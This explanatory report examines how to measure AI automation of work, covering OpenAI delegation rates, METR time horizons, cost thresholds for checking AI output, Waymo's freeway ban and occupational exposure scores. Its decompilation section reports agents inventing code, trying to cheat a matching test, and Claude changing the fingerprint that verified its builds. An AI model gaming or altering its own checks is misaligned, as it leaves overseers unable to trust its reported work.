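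Slow feedback doesn't explain this failure, because the empty answers were in Astra's own data and it could have rerun a few of them with a higher cap. It needed to check whether its own setup was at fault, much as Brian Cantwell Smith would have doubted his eyes if his coffee cup had seemed to jump.

In a design task, Claude Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch AI's graphics but produced a chart with too much information, while an Epoch AI designer produced a clean, simple one. Designers learn what to leave out partly from colleagues' reactions to earlier drafts, and finished examples don't show what the designer removed. In general, the models did better at coding and data analysis than at picking up patterns from examples or exercising judgement.

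Epoch AI also removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Staff now partly automate that step in their daily work. Removing tasks once a model can do them keeps the average score down. If the chart task had stayed in as a sixth category with full marks, the leading average would have been about 71%. A test that always drops such tasks could stay near 65% for years while AI automated more and more office work.

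### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers hand over

OpenAI's researchers use agents all day, so the company can measure how often the agents succeed at work that somebody wanted done. It published its first results in September, in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), and followed them on 18 November with a second *Research acceleration* report from OpenAI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the later estimates of how often agents finished a task without human intervention:

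| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success varied widely between kinds of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded on their own 79% of the time at monitoring new models for problems during training, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs a finished model for its users. Task length could explain some of this difference if monitoring tasks tend to be shorter. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the 25% as a 75% failure rate, but an agent that finishes a task after a researcher corrects it halfway hasn't exactly failed, even though it didn't succeed on its own.

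Such corrections are common. In the data behind the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention, so counting only unaided successes would have cut the success rate on those tasks by more than half. The unaided rate is the better guide to automation, though the higher rate better reflects how useful agents are to someone who keeps working alongside them.

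For the September report, OpenAI had an AI agent classify the outcome of each task and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The November report used an updated method. Leaving out uncertain tasks could change the measured success rate a lot. If 40 of 100 tasks had unclear outcomes and agents succeeded on 46% of the other 60, they could have succeeded on anywhere from 28 to 68 of the 100. Tasks that call for judgement are probably overrepresented among the unclear ones, because their results are harder to grade.

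Changes in people's behaviour provide some evidence that doesn't depend on a grader. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts also declined in a main internal channel for technical help, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. Researchers want their experiments fixed, so they would be unlikely to stop asking colleagues if agents' answers didn't work.

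Researchers also value agents highly, though less than some estimates of AI's effect on research would suggest. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If 60% of a team with agents gets as much done as the whole team without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive (1/0.6). That is far below the tenfold speed-up that Cotra inferred for Anthropic's researchers. The companies differ, and hypothetical answers are unreliable, but people who worked ten times as fast with agents would probably give up much more than 40% of their team for them.

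OpenAI's interviewees still criticised agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

### How delegation changes the success rate

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents between March and October, so the rise from 23% to 46% doesn't show how much the agents themselves improved. In the following hypothetical example, every task would take a person two to four hours, but some are much easier for an agent than others.

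| Situation | Success on easier tasks | Success on harder tasks | Share of easier tasks | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70% | 10% | 22% | 23% |
| Same agents, better choice of tasks | 70% | 10% | 60% | 46% |
| Better agents, more ambitious requests | 90% | 30% | 20% | 42% |

In the second row, the agents haven't improved, but the success rate doubles because researchers have learned what agents are good at. In the third, the agents are better at both kinds of task than in the second, but the overall rate is lower because researchers now trust them with harder work.

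Both effects were probably present at OpenAI. Researchers had months of practice, which should have helped them choose suitable tasks. But the September report found that they were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level work, which lowers the success rate. Sorting tasks by length removes part of this effect, though three-hour tasks can still become harder in ways that their length doesn't reflect. The agents almost certainly improved, since other measures rose quickly over the same months, but nobody can say how much of the doubling came from that improvement.

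The success rate also excludes tasks that researchers keep for themselves. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of what agents wrote for OpenAI's researchers in August. An agent could succeed at every task it received without ever deciding which experiments to run. A lab could get a better estimate by giving agents a random sample of all its researchers' tasks, including those nobody would normally delegate. That would waste some expensive time, which may be why labs publish figures on delegated work instead.

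### Sixteen minutes or a working week

Naam used OpenAI's figures and data Google published about its Gemini 4 Argon model to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart are badly wrong. An extrapolation of that chart put the best models' 80% time horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September. Naam calculated that this was 133 times the horizon on real work inside OpenAI and 177 times the horizon inside Google, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

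OpenAI's October figures give a slightly higher number. On METR's curve, the odds of success at a task of length t are (h/t)^β, where h is the 50% horizon. The geometric mean of the two-to-four-hour band is about 2.8 hours, and that of the next band is twice as long. The success rates in the two bands are 46% and 35%, which are odds of about 0.85 and 0.54. Doubling the length therefore divides the odds by about 1.58, so β is about 0.66. The 50% horizon is then about 2.2 hours, and the 80% horizon is 2.2 × (1/4)^(1/0.66) ≈ 0.27 hours, or 16 minutes.

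The same calculation for March shows how much depends on the choice of 80%.

| Horizon on OpenAI's delegated tasks | March | October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon, the length of task that agents complete half the time, doubled about every five months on real work, not much slower than the 3.6 months METR found on its own tasks. The 80% horizon hardly changed, because the success rate grew proportionally more on longer tasks, which flattened the curve of success against task length. The 80% figures are extrapolated from only two bands of task length, and neither contains a task anywhere near as short as 16 minutes. Measured success on tasks of ten to thirty minutes would be much better evidence of reliability.

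The benchmark side of the comparison is also an extrapolation, which converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR horizons. With a β of 0.66, a model with an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would have a 50% horizon of about 217 hours. Even with a β of 1, it would be 107 hours. In November, Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at about a working week. A good part of the 133-fold gap therefore comes from the difference between the extrapolation and METR's own later estimate. That part supports Naam's complaint about the forecasts, but it isn't a difference between benchmarks and real work. Naam's other ratios, 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, are fairer because they compare each company's internal figure with the benchmark estimate for its own model.

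If METR's estimate of a working week means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, it is 18 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours. Some of that gap comes from measuring different things. METR times people who are new to a task. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code and works three times as fast, its 2.2 hours would be 6.6 on METR's scale. Some real requests are also impossible, because the idea behind them doesn't work or the researcher abandons it, an objection Naam also discusses. If a fifth of OpenAI's delegated tasks were impossible, the 50% horizon on the rest would be 4.1 hours and the 80% horizon 44 minutes. Together, the two adjustments would shrink the gap to about threefold.

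Other differences would widen the gap. Researchers delegate tasks that they expect agents to manage, so agents' horizon would be shorter on all of the researchers' work than on the delegated tasks. Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes may have the same effect.

A large gap between kinds of work wouldn't contradict METR's results. METR had already found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks, and it warns that the measure doesn't suit every set of tasks. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR nevertheless expected that horizons of seconds or minutes in weaker domains might grow to days or weeks within five years. Naam's comparison is a good reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job an employer can hand over to AI. It is much weaker evidence that progress on real work is slow, because OpenAI's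 data show slow progress only at the success rate where the measurements are least reliable.

### What it means for Claude to lead a task

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. Claude counts as leading a task if it does most of the work from a broad prompt, under human supervision. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude finds out why a data pipeline has broken, repairs and tests it, and then asks an engineer whether to deploy the repair. Because the engineer still makes the final decision, the 26% does not measure fully automated work.

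The index weights each task by human working time. If Claude leads ten one-hour tasks and a person leads one 30-hour project, Claude has led ten of the eleven tasks but 25% of the work. The weighting keeps many small jobs from dominating the result, but the figure still depends on how someone divides the work into tasks and estimates their length.

Claude supplied some of the ratings in the index, so Anthropic was partly relying on its own product to assess that product's contribution. But a constant bias wouldn't explain the rise. If the ratings had been double what they should have been throughout, the true figures would be under 0.5% and 13%, which is proportionally the same rise. A bias that changed over time would be more serious, for example if newer versions of Claude gave AI a higher rating than older versions would for the same contribution.

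The definition can also make gradual progress look sudden. Suppose Claude did 45% of every task in February and 55% in August. Its share of the work would have grown by ten percentage points, but the share of tasks it led would have jumped from 0% to 100%. In practice Claude's share varies from task to task, which would smooth out the jump, but the share of tasks it leads can still rise much faster than its share of the work.

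Asking employees instead may not give a better answer. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's survey of how staff used its models provided little evidence about overall risk. METR criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions, and noted that it had found it hard in its own research to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

None of these measures directly shows how much faster the research goes. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times the historical rate, but the estimate covers only clearly defined tasks. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found that AI had automated some components of the company's AI research but had not significantly accelerated the research as a whole. Anthropic may be further ahead, or the two assessments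 may have used different standards for acceleration.

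## When a task is close to being automated

An OpenAI agent finished 46% of tasks of two to four hours without help. An agent with that success rate may be worth trying on all such tasks or on none, depending on how much a failure costs, how long it takes to spot one, and whether anyone will let the agent act. An employer can find these out without first deciding whether AI has judgement.

### Five conditions

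An employer can hand a task over to AI once five conditions hold. The last column applies them to a paralegal's summary of a client's medical records.

| Condition | How to check it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable quality | Show unlabelled results to the person who will use them | The lawyer would use the summary without changes |
| Reliability suited to the stakes | Count the failures over many ordinary cases and estimate their cost | The summary almost never omits an injury that affects the claim |
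| Lower total cost | Add up the model, the checking and the redoing | The firm spends less than it would on the paralegal's time |
| Access to the context | List what the worker consults and see whether the model can reach it | The software can tell that one hospital hasn't replied |
| Permission to act | Ask what the law, the insurer and the client allow | The client accepts a summary that no person has read |

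A task is close to being automated if all five conditions hold, or if only one fails and there is a specific reason to expect that to change soon. An average across the five would be misleading, because strength in one condition doesn't make up for failure in another. Most benchmarks test only the first condition and part of the second.

### How often the model has to be right

Suppose a person charges $100 for a task, the model costs $2 per attempt and checking a result costs $15. Let p be the share of results that are acceptable. If someone checks every result and a person redoes the failures, the average cost is

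$2 + $15 + (1 − p) × $100

This is less than $100 once p is above 17%, so a model that fails four times in five can still save money.

If nobody checks, the firm saves the $15 but pays for the damage that errors do. With a loss of L per error, the average cost is

$2 + (1 − p) × L

If each error costs $1,000, using the AI unchecked is cheaper than the person only when p is above 90%. At $100,000 per error, p has to be above 99.9%.

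An AI being cheaper than a person isn't a good enough reason to stop checking its work. At the 90% threshold, unchecked work costs $100 on average, while checked work costs about $27. Dropping the check is worthwhile only when the $15 saved is more than the cost of the extra damage, which requires a much higher p. The 17% figure is based on a reviewer who never misses an error. The table shows the share of acceptable results needed in each case.

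| How the firm uses the model | $1,000 lost per missed error | $100,000 lost per missed error |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect review, cheaper than the person | 17% | 17% |
| Review that misses one error in ten, cheaper than the person | 56% | 99.2% |
| No review, cheaper than the person | 90.2% | 99.9% |
| No review, cheaper than a perfect review | 98.3% | 99.985% |

When errors are very expensive, a reviewer who misses some of them offers little protection, so the model has to be right more than 99% of the time even when someone checks its work.

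These thresholds are too strict in one respect, because they assume the person never makes mistakes. If the person also makes the $100,000 mistake in 2% of cases, the person's expected cost is $2,100, and the unchecked model needs to be right only about 97.9% of the time. As the stakes rise, the wage matters less and the comparison depends more on which of the two makes fewer serious errors.

A firm also has to estimate p. If a model gets 29 results right in a row, that is reasonable evidence of a success rate above 90%, since a model at exactly 90% would do so less than 5% of the time. Equally strong evidence of a rate above 99.9% takes about 3,000 correct results in a row. At $15 a check, the firm would spend $45,000 before it had enough evidence to stop checking.

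Patwardhan and colleagues did a similar calculation for GDPval's published tasks, using measured review times. An expert's work cost $361 on average and a review cost $86, so trying a model first saves money if its win rate is above about 24%. GPT-4o won 12.5% of its comparisons, and trying it first would have raised the cost by about 11%. GPT-5 won 39% and would have cut the cost by about 15%. A GPT-5 attempt cost about 76 cents, so nearly all the remaining cost was for people to check its work and redo the failures.

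That calculation assumes an expert redoes the task whenever the model's version isn't better than the human one, even if it is good enough to use. At most 18% of GPT-5's work was unfit for use. If a firm that knows what it will accept redid only that work, its average cost would fall to about $152, a saving of 58% instead of 15%.

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. GPT-5 would save about $360 a task if nobody reviewed its work. If one result in 55 were catastrophic, a cost of about $20,000 per catastrophe would cancel that saving, even without counting the cost of results that were bad but not catastrophic.

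Assistance therefore becomes profitable long before replacement does. In the $1,000 example, a firm with a careful reviewer does best to use the model and check its work whenever the model's success rate is between 17% and 98%. A task could stay in that range for years while the model steadily improved.

### Rising tides and crashing waves

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied how tasks move through that range. In what they call a "crashing wave", AI quickly goes from nearly always failing at a group of tasks to nearly always succeeding. In a "rising tide", success improves gradually on many tasks at once, which would give workers much more warning.

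The researchers used GPT-4 to select 63% of the tasks on O*NET's list as ones where a language model could save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 then wrote short, self-contained scenarios for each selected task, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered them. Workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A 7 meant a manager would accept the answer without edits. The July 2026 version of the study covers 6,648 tasks and 60,845 ratings.

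| Standard | Average of all 41 models | Projection for the best models in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable without edits (7 or more) | 60% | 88–97% |
| At least as good as an average worker (8 or more) | 50% | 85–96% |
| Better than an average worker (9) | 27% | 78–91% |

The results look like a tide, with short and long tasks improving by similar amounts. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Success also fell only slowly with length. When tasks were ten times as long, a 60% success rate fell to about 53%. On the steeper curve that Mertens and colleagues estimated from METR's data, it would fall to about 34%.

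Time horizons are hard to interpret when success rates fall only slightly as tasks get longer. The study found that the length of task models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's figure. But doubling a task's length lowered success by only about two percentage points, so a gain of about two points was enough to double the time horizon. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to report the success rate, which rose by 8 to 10 points a year.

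An earlier version of the study, with fewer than a third as many ratings, gave a similar forecast, which ZDNET's *New MIT jobs report* (2026) quotes as 80–95% by 2029. These projections reach the range where unchecked AI starts to beat a person on low-stakes tasks, but they remain well short of 99.9%. On the study's trend, the odds of success grow by a little over 40% a year. The success rate on a typical task, 70% in late 2025, would pass 90% in about four years and 99.9% in about seventeen. The seventeen-year estimate extrapolates far beyond the data, and models released since August 2025 are much stronger, so the true dates could be much earlier. Mertens and colleagues call their projections an upper bound, because growth in computing power may slow.

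The sample has limits that probably make the models look better than they are. Each scenario contained all the information needed, so the study couldn't test access to context. The models didn't have to open files, use software or talk to anyone. The researchers also told them to keep answers under 700 words, but the average task took a person more than ten hours, and a few hundred words can seldom be the whole product of that much work. Some raters may have accepted a good outline of the job, which would help explain why longer tasks seemed barely harder. The researchers point out that most answers were well under the limit, but this doesn't show that a short answer was enough.

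The average could also rise smoothly while individual tasks changed abruptly. If one task in ten went from 0% to 100% success and the rest stayed the same, average success would rise by ten points. The study has at most two scenarios per task, too few to distinguish this from a small improvement on every task. The study is good evidence that progress on text tasks won't overtake whole occupations in a single year, but weaker evidence that a person who does one particular task will see the change coming.

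### Rebuilding games from their finished code

Game studios write source code, which a compiler turns into the machine code that runs on a console or PC. Decompiling a game means reconstructing readable source code from that machine code. In "matching" decompilation, the strictest kind, the new source has to compile into exactly the same bytes as the original.

Reverse engineering a moderately sized video game used to take a group of volunteers years, according to the administrator of decomp.dev, a website that tracked such projects. In October 2026 the administrator announced that the site was closing. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports that people using AI had overrun the community and were far outpacing human programmers.

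The comparison with the original is a large part of the reason. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* explains that this comparison gives an agent a pass or fail result as often as needed, without a person grading the work. In the cost example, the $15 check becomes almost free. An agent that succeeds once in twenty attempts at $2 each then costs $40 per success, still less than half the price of the person. The other conditions were also easy to meet. Nearly all the context was in the game's own files, a failed attempt harmed nobody, and hobbyists didn't need an employer's approval.

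*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes a project that went without the check. Three agents decompiled a first-person shooter and a fourth reviewed their work, but nobody had defined what counted as correct. After a month they had covered about 80% of the game. It launched, showed its menu and loaded maps, and the code was easy to read. But the code was wrong, because the agents had invented some of the logic and left some out. The reviewing agent had accepted the excuses they wrote in their comments.

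Heumann then added an automatic test of whether each rebuilt function matched the original. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* reports that the agents at first tried to cheat the test but eventually rebuilt 99% of the functions, with 83% matching byte for byte. Heumann put the cost at about €1,200 with subscriptions, or at least $200,000 without them. Whether the cost condition held therefore depended heavily on which price the user paid.

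A check is useful only if the agent can't alter it. Chris Lewis, a hobbyist who used agents to decompile the Nintendo 64 game Snowboard Kids 2, had a script that compared each build with a digital fingerprint of the original. When Claude couldn't get one function to match, it changed the fingerprint. Lewis says in *The Long Tail of LLM-Assisted Decompilation* that he had to discard all the work done after that point.

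TechSpot also notes that volunteers had already spent five or six years on many of the games that AI finished. Agents can now do most of the matching, but the volunteers also wanted to understand the code, and no test measures that. In a closing statement quoted in VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026), the administrator says decompilation was mainly a way to learn how games work, and complains about people who release versions of games without understanding the code.

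### Driverless cars on freeways

California barred Waymo's driverless taxis from its freeways in November 2026, although they do well on the usual measure of reliability. Fortune reported the same month that, in Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's autonomous cars from state freeways on 11 November because they kept entering work zones despite earlier corrective measures, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) describes two incidents that preceded the ban. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. In the other incident, a Waymo car tried to pass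 highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. Waymo replied that the construction incident had caused no collisions or injuries.

Both the company and the regulator could be right. Crash statistics count harm that has already happened. Nobody was hurt in these incidents, so they wouldn't have changed the 82% figure. Most of the 270 million miles were also ordinary driving, so the average is weak evidence about how a car handles a closed lane with workers in it, which it may meet only rarely.

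Software errors can also be more alike than human errors. When one driver misreads a row of cones, the next may well read it correctly, but cars running the same software can all make the same mistake, as three did on Route 101. A software fault could affect the whole fleet until engineers fix it. The thresholds above treat errors as independent, so they understate the danger of a fault that many copies of a system share.

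The restriction covered only freeways, where Waymo had been driving in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The company stopped freeway rides in all five, but its taxis continued on city streets. The same car met the conditions on a street in San Francisco and failed one of them on the freeway a few miles away, so "driving" is too broad a task to call automated or not.

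### Radiology

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that software would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten.

Hospitals kept hiring. In 2025, Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* that American radiology programmes had offered a record 1,208 training positions that year. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic had more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction.

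Software did become good at reading many kinds of image. Mousa counted more than 700 radiology models that American regulators had cleared, but most detect one kind of problem on one kind of scan. A hospital would need many of these models to cover a day's work, and a doctor would still have to notice any problem that none of them was built to detect. General-purpose models may remove that obstacle, but they won't by themselves change who has to sign the report.

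Reading scans is also only part of a radiologist's job. Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI took over all of that and needed no checking, each radiologist could handle at most about 1.6 times as many patients (1/0.64). Hospitals would need fewer radiologists only if demand for scans grew by less than that, and quicker, cheaper readings tend to increase demand. So even a correct forecast about reading scans would have been a poor guide to whether to train as a radiologist.

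### Which signs were useful

An agent's ability to work through the night unsupervised was the most useful early sign that game decompilation was close to being automated. In *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude*, Lewis describes having Claude work on one function after another while a script checked each result. The project advanced more in the next three weeks than in the previous three months, without any sudden large improvement in Claude. The work no longer had to wait for Lewis, which was possible only because checking the results no longer required a person.

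The slowdown that followed was temporary. Lewis first expected about 79% of the functions to be within reach, and the project then stalled at around 75%, "this time perhaps for good". Less than two years after the work began, Lewis announced in *Snowboard Kids 2 is 100% Decompiled* that every function matched. Newer models helped with the hardest functions, although Lewis gives more credit to other hobbyists than to any model. A plateau with one generation of models is poor evidence of how the next will perform, especially if people are still working on the problem.

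Visible progress misled Heumann in the opposite direction, because a game that starts and loads its maps looks nearly finished. The agents' work improved only after Heumann began testing each function instead of relying on that impression. An employer who watches an impressive demonstration may be misled in much the same way as Heumann was in the first month.

The freeway ban on Waymo's driverless cars was foreseeable from repeated incidents of the same kind, but not from the crash rate. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo had already halted freeway rides once in 2026 over safety problems. A mistake that recurs after an attempted repair suggests that the developer hasn't found its cause, so regulators have good reason to weigh it more heavily than a low average crash rate.

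In radiology, better image recognition was a sign of progress on one task, but Hinton mistakenly treated it as a forecast for the whole occupation. A breakdown of radiologists' working hours and a list of who has to approve a diagnosis would have been more informative, and both were available at the time.

Three cases are too few to show how often any of these signs is right, and the good signs are easier to pick out afterwards. But the cases suggest looking for changes in whatever is holding a task back. A free, reliable check made an enormous difference when the obstacle was the cost of reviewing, while a better model did little for a task that needed a signature. A condition that has been met can also stop being met, as happened when Waymo's cars went back to taking passengers on the slower streets.

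## Which occupations are exposed, and what an exposure score means

Checking the conditions for automation one task at a time would take far too long for a whole economy. Researchers comparing hundreds of occupations use exposure scores, which estimate how far AI could affect the tasks in each one. A high score doesn't mean an employer can hand the work over to AI, because the score leaves out most of those conditions.

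Some exposure scores are based on opinions about each job or task, some on the abilities a job requires, and others on records of what people use AI for. The choice of method can change which workers appear most exposed. Low-paid workers were the most exposed in an influential set of scores from 2013, but higher-paid workers are in most scores published since 2020.

### The 47% estimate

In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) describes their method. Frey and Osborne labelled 70 occupations by hand as fully automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model to predict those labels from nine O*NET ratings of things that machines found hard. Four were social (perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others),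 two were creative, and three involved dexterity or working in awkward positions. The model gave each of 702 occupations a probability of being automatable.

Frey and Osborne counted an occupation as high-risk if its probability of automation was above 70%, and 47% of American workers were in such occupations. They were estimating what technology might become able to do over an unspecified period, "perhaps a decade or two". They did not estimate how many jobs firms would actually automate, so the 47% is not a prediction of how many jobs would disappear.

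The probabilities are also easy to misread. The model gave restaurant cooks a 96% probability of belonging with the jobs the researchers had labelled automatable. That doesn't mean machines could do 96% of a cook's tasks, or that 96% of cooks would be replaced. If the 70 labels were wrong, the model would have spread the mistake to hundreds of other occupations.

Later writers have often misquoted the figure, as Gupta and Kumar do when they give it as 47% of occupations rather than of employment. They also describe the main reply, by Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, who looked at tasks and allowed for differences between people with the same job title. A score for a whole occupation treats a bookkeeper who enters invoices all day the same as one who spends half the week advising clients. Their approach lowered the estimated high-risk share to between 9% and 14% across the OECD's mostly rich member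 countries.

### Rating tasks one by one

The most widely used scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). Human raters and GPT-4 sorted O*NET's tasks by whether a language model could at least halve the time a person needs, with no loss of quality. They rated each task as exposed to a model alone, exposed only with additional software built around the model, or not exposed.

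Suppose an occupation has ten equally important tasks. Two are exposed to a model alone, four only with added software, and four not at all. The occupation's score depends on how much weight is given to the four tasks that need added software. The last column shows how the same choice affected the results for real occupations, based on the human ratings.

| Credit for tasks that need added software | Score of the ten-task occupation | US workers with at least half their tasks exposed |
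|---|---|---|
| None (called α) | 0.2 | 3% |
| Half (β) | 0.2 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.4 | 19% |
| Full (ζ) | 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 | 49% |

Eloundou and colleagues mostly use β, which gives half weight to tasks that need additional software, because they reason that building the software takes further investment. The weight of one half is a convention and isn't based on measurement.

An exposure score of 1 would mean that AI could halve the time for every task in an occupation. A person might still be doing the other half, so even that score wouldn't mean the occupation was automated. The paper's best-known result, that about 80% of US workers have at least 10% of their tasks exposed, is even weaker evidence of automation. Someone who could write emails twice as fast but did everything else as before might easily be counted among that 80%.

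Eloundou and colleagues also estimate that AI with added software could help people do between 47% and 56% of all tasks faster. The lower figure matches Frey and Osborne's 47% by coincidence. Their figure is the share of workers in occupations that machines might take over completely.

Task weighting also makes some difference. The published scores usually give O*NET's core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones. If the two tasks exposed to a model alone were supplemental and the other eight were core, the example's β would fall from 0.40 to 0.33. The scores don't otherwise reflect how much a task matters to the job, and Eloundou and colleagues admit that this produces some odd results, such as fairly high exposure for barbers.

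The human raters knew a lot about language models but came from a narrow range of occupations, so they often judged work they had never done. Their ratings matched GPT-4's fairly well on overall exposure but much less on what a model could speed up by itself, where the correlation was only 0.22. For example, GPT-4 rated every task of a mathematician as exposed to a model alone, while the human raters thought many of those tasks would need added software.

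### From abilities and from use

Felten, Raj and Seamans published an exposure score in 2021 that is based on abilities instead of tasks. They asked 2,000 people online whether each of ten areas where AI was advancing quickly, such as translation and image recognition, could be used for 52 human abilities in O*NET. An occupation's score depends on how important and common the exposed abilities are in it. Gupta and Kumar use a similar method and give AI 0.95 for understanding written text but 0.10 for manual dexterity. A job that relied only on those two abilities, and three times as much on the first, would score (3 × 0.95 + 0.10)/4 ≈ 0.74.

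Felten and colleagues put their final scores on a relative scale, where 0 is the average occupation. Genetic counsellors have the highest score, 1.53, which means that their work draws unusually heavily on abilities that AI also has. The score doesn't correspond to any share of their tasks.

Exposure scores based on how people use AI don't require anyone to guess what it can do. In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic published a measure called observed exposure, which draws on the company's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. A task counts only if Eloundou and colleagues rated it feasible and it appears often enough in Claude's work-related traffic. It gets full weight if people hand it over completely and half weight if they only use Claude for help.

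In the ten-task occupation, suppose people use Claude for three tasks. They always delegate the first, delegate the second half the time and get help with it the other half, and only get help with the third. If the tasks take equal time and all three pass the feasibility test, observed exposure is (1 + 0.75 + 0.5)/10 = 22.5%.

The share of Claude use that is automation depends partly on which product people use. Anthropic found in September 2025 that 77% of business use through its programming interface was automation, compared with about half of use on the Claude website. According to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), 52% of work use on the website was augmentation, down from 57% a year earlier.

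Despite its name, observed exposure also depends partly on the 2023 ratings. A task rated infeasible in 2023 scores zero, however often people use Claude for it. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) warns that scores built partly from theoretical exposure can't serve as independent evidence of how widely people have adopted AI. The problem is small so far, since tasks rated infeasible make up only 3% of the Claude use that Anthropic observed. It could grow as AI becomes able to do things that looked impossible in early 2023.

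A score of zero may also just mean that people do the work with another company's product. And use doesn't show that the AI did the task well. Anthropic addressed this second problem in January 2026 with a version that weights each task by Claude's success rate. Data entry keyers and database architects still scored as highly exposed.

### The same occupations under different scores

The scores differ most for cooks. Frey and Osborne gave restaurant cooks a 96% probability of being automatable. Eloundou and colleagues' β averages only 0.06 for the group of jobs that need the least preparation, which includes food preparation workers and dishwashers. Cooks have no observed exposure. These scores can all be reasonable because Frey and Osborne considered any computer-controlled machine, including a kitchen robot, while the later scores cover only what a language model and its software can do.

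Frey and Osborne gave lawyers a 3.5% probability of automation, but Felten and colleagues' score places them among the most exposed occupations, because so much of their work is reading, writing and explaining. The GPT-4 ratings put legal occupations in between, with an average β of 0.49. Data on Claude use may understate lawyers' exposure, because many of them use specialist legal software that Anthropic can't observe.

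Teachers also rank near the top on Felten and colleagues' score, and Steele and Cruz found that people use Claude heavily for lesson plans and explanations. But teaching is one of the few activities where people mostly use Claude for help and rarely delegate the work to it. A score that counted both kinds of use equally would make teaching look as close to automation as data entry.

Computer programmers score high on both theoretical and observed exposure. Anthropic calculates that language models could in theory speed up 94% of the tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, while Claude covers 33% of them. Programmers have the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%.

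Two scores can also agree on an occupation for different reasons. Telemarketers rank in the top two on both Frey and Osborne's score and a separate automation score by Eloundou and colleagues, although Steele and Cruz found no correlation between the two rankings as a whole. Reading from a script requires little negotiation or originality, which raises the first score, and is easy for a language model, which raises the second.

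The disagreements between scores matter to anyone choosing a career. Frey and Osborne's probabilities fall steeply as salaries rise, while the four most recent scores that Steele and Cruz compared rise with salary. Steele and Cruz average five of the scores, and on that average, healthcare practitioners have the best combination of high pay and low exposure. Averaging makes the result less sensitive to one odd method, but it mixes answers to different questions. Because this average combines data from patent filings and Claude conversations, it is hard to say what a student should conclude from it.

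### High and low in the newest indices

| Index | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's observed exposure (March 2026) | Computer programmers (75%), customer service representatives, data entry keyers (67%) | Cooks, motorcycle mechanics, lifeguards and bartenders (all 0%) |
| Steele and Cruz's own score, from Claude and ChatGPT use (July 2026) | Data warehousing specialists, business intelligence analysts | Work that people rarely bring to either product |
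| *Who Counts as Exposed?* (November 2026) | Market research analysts (89%), paralegals (86%) | General paediatricians (5%), court reporters (21%) |

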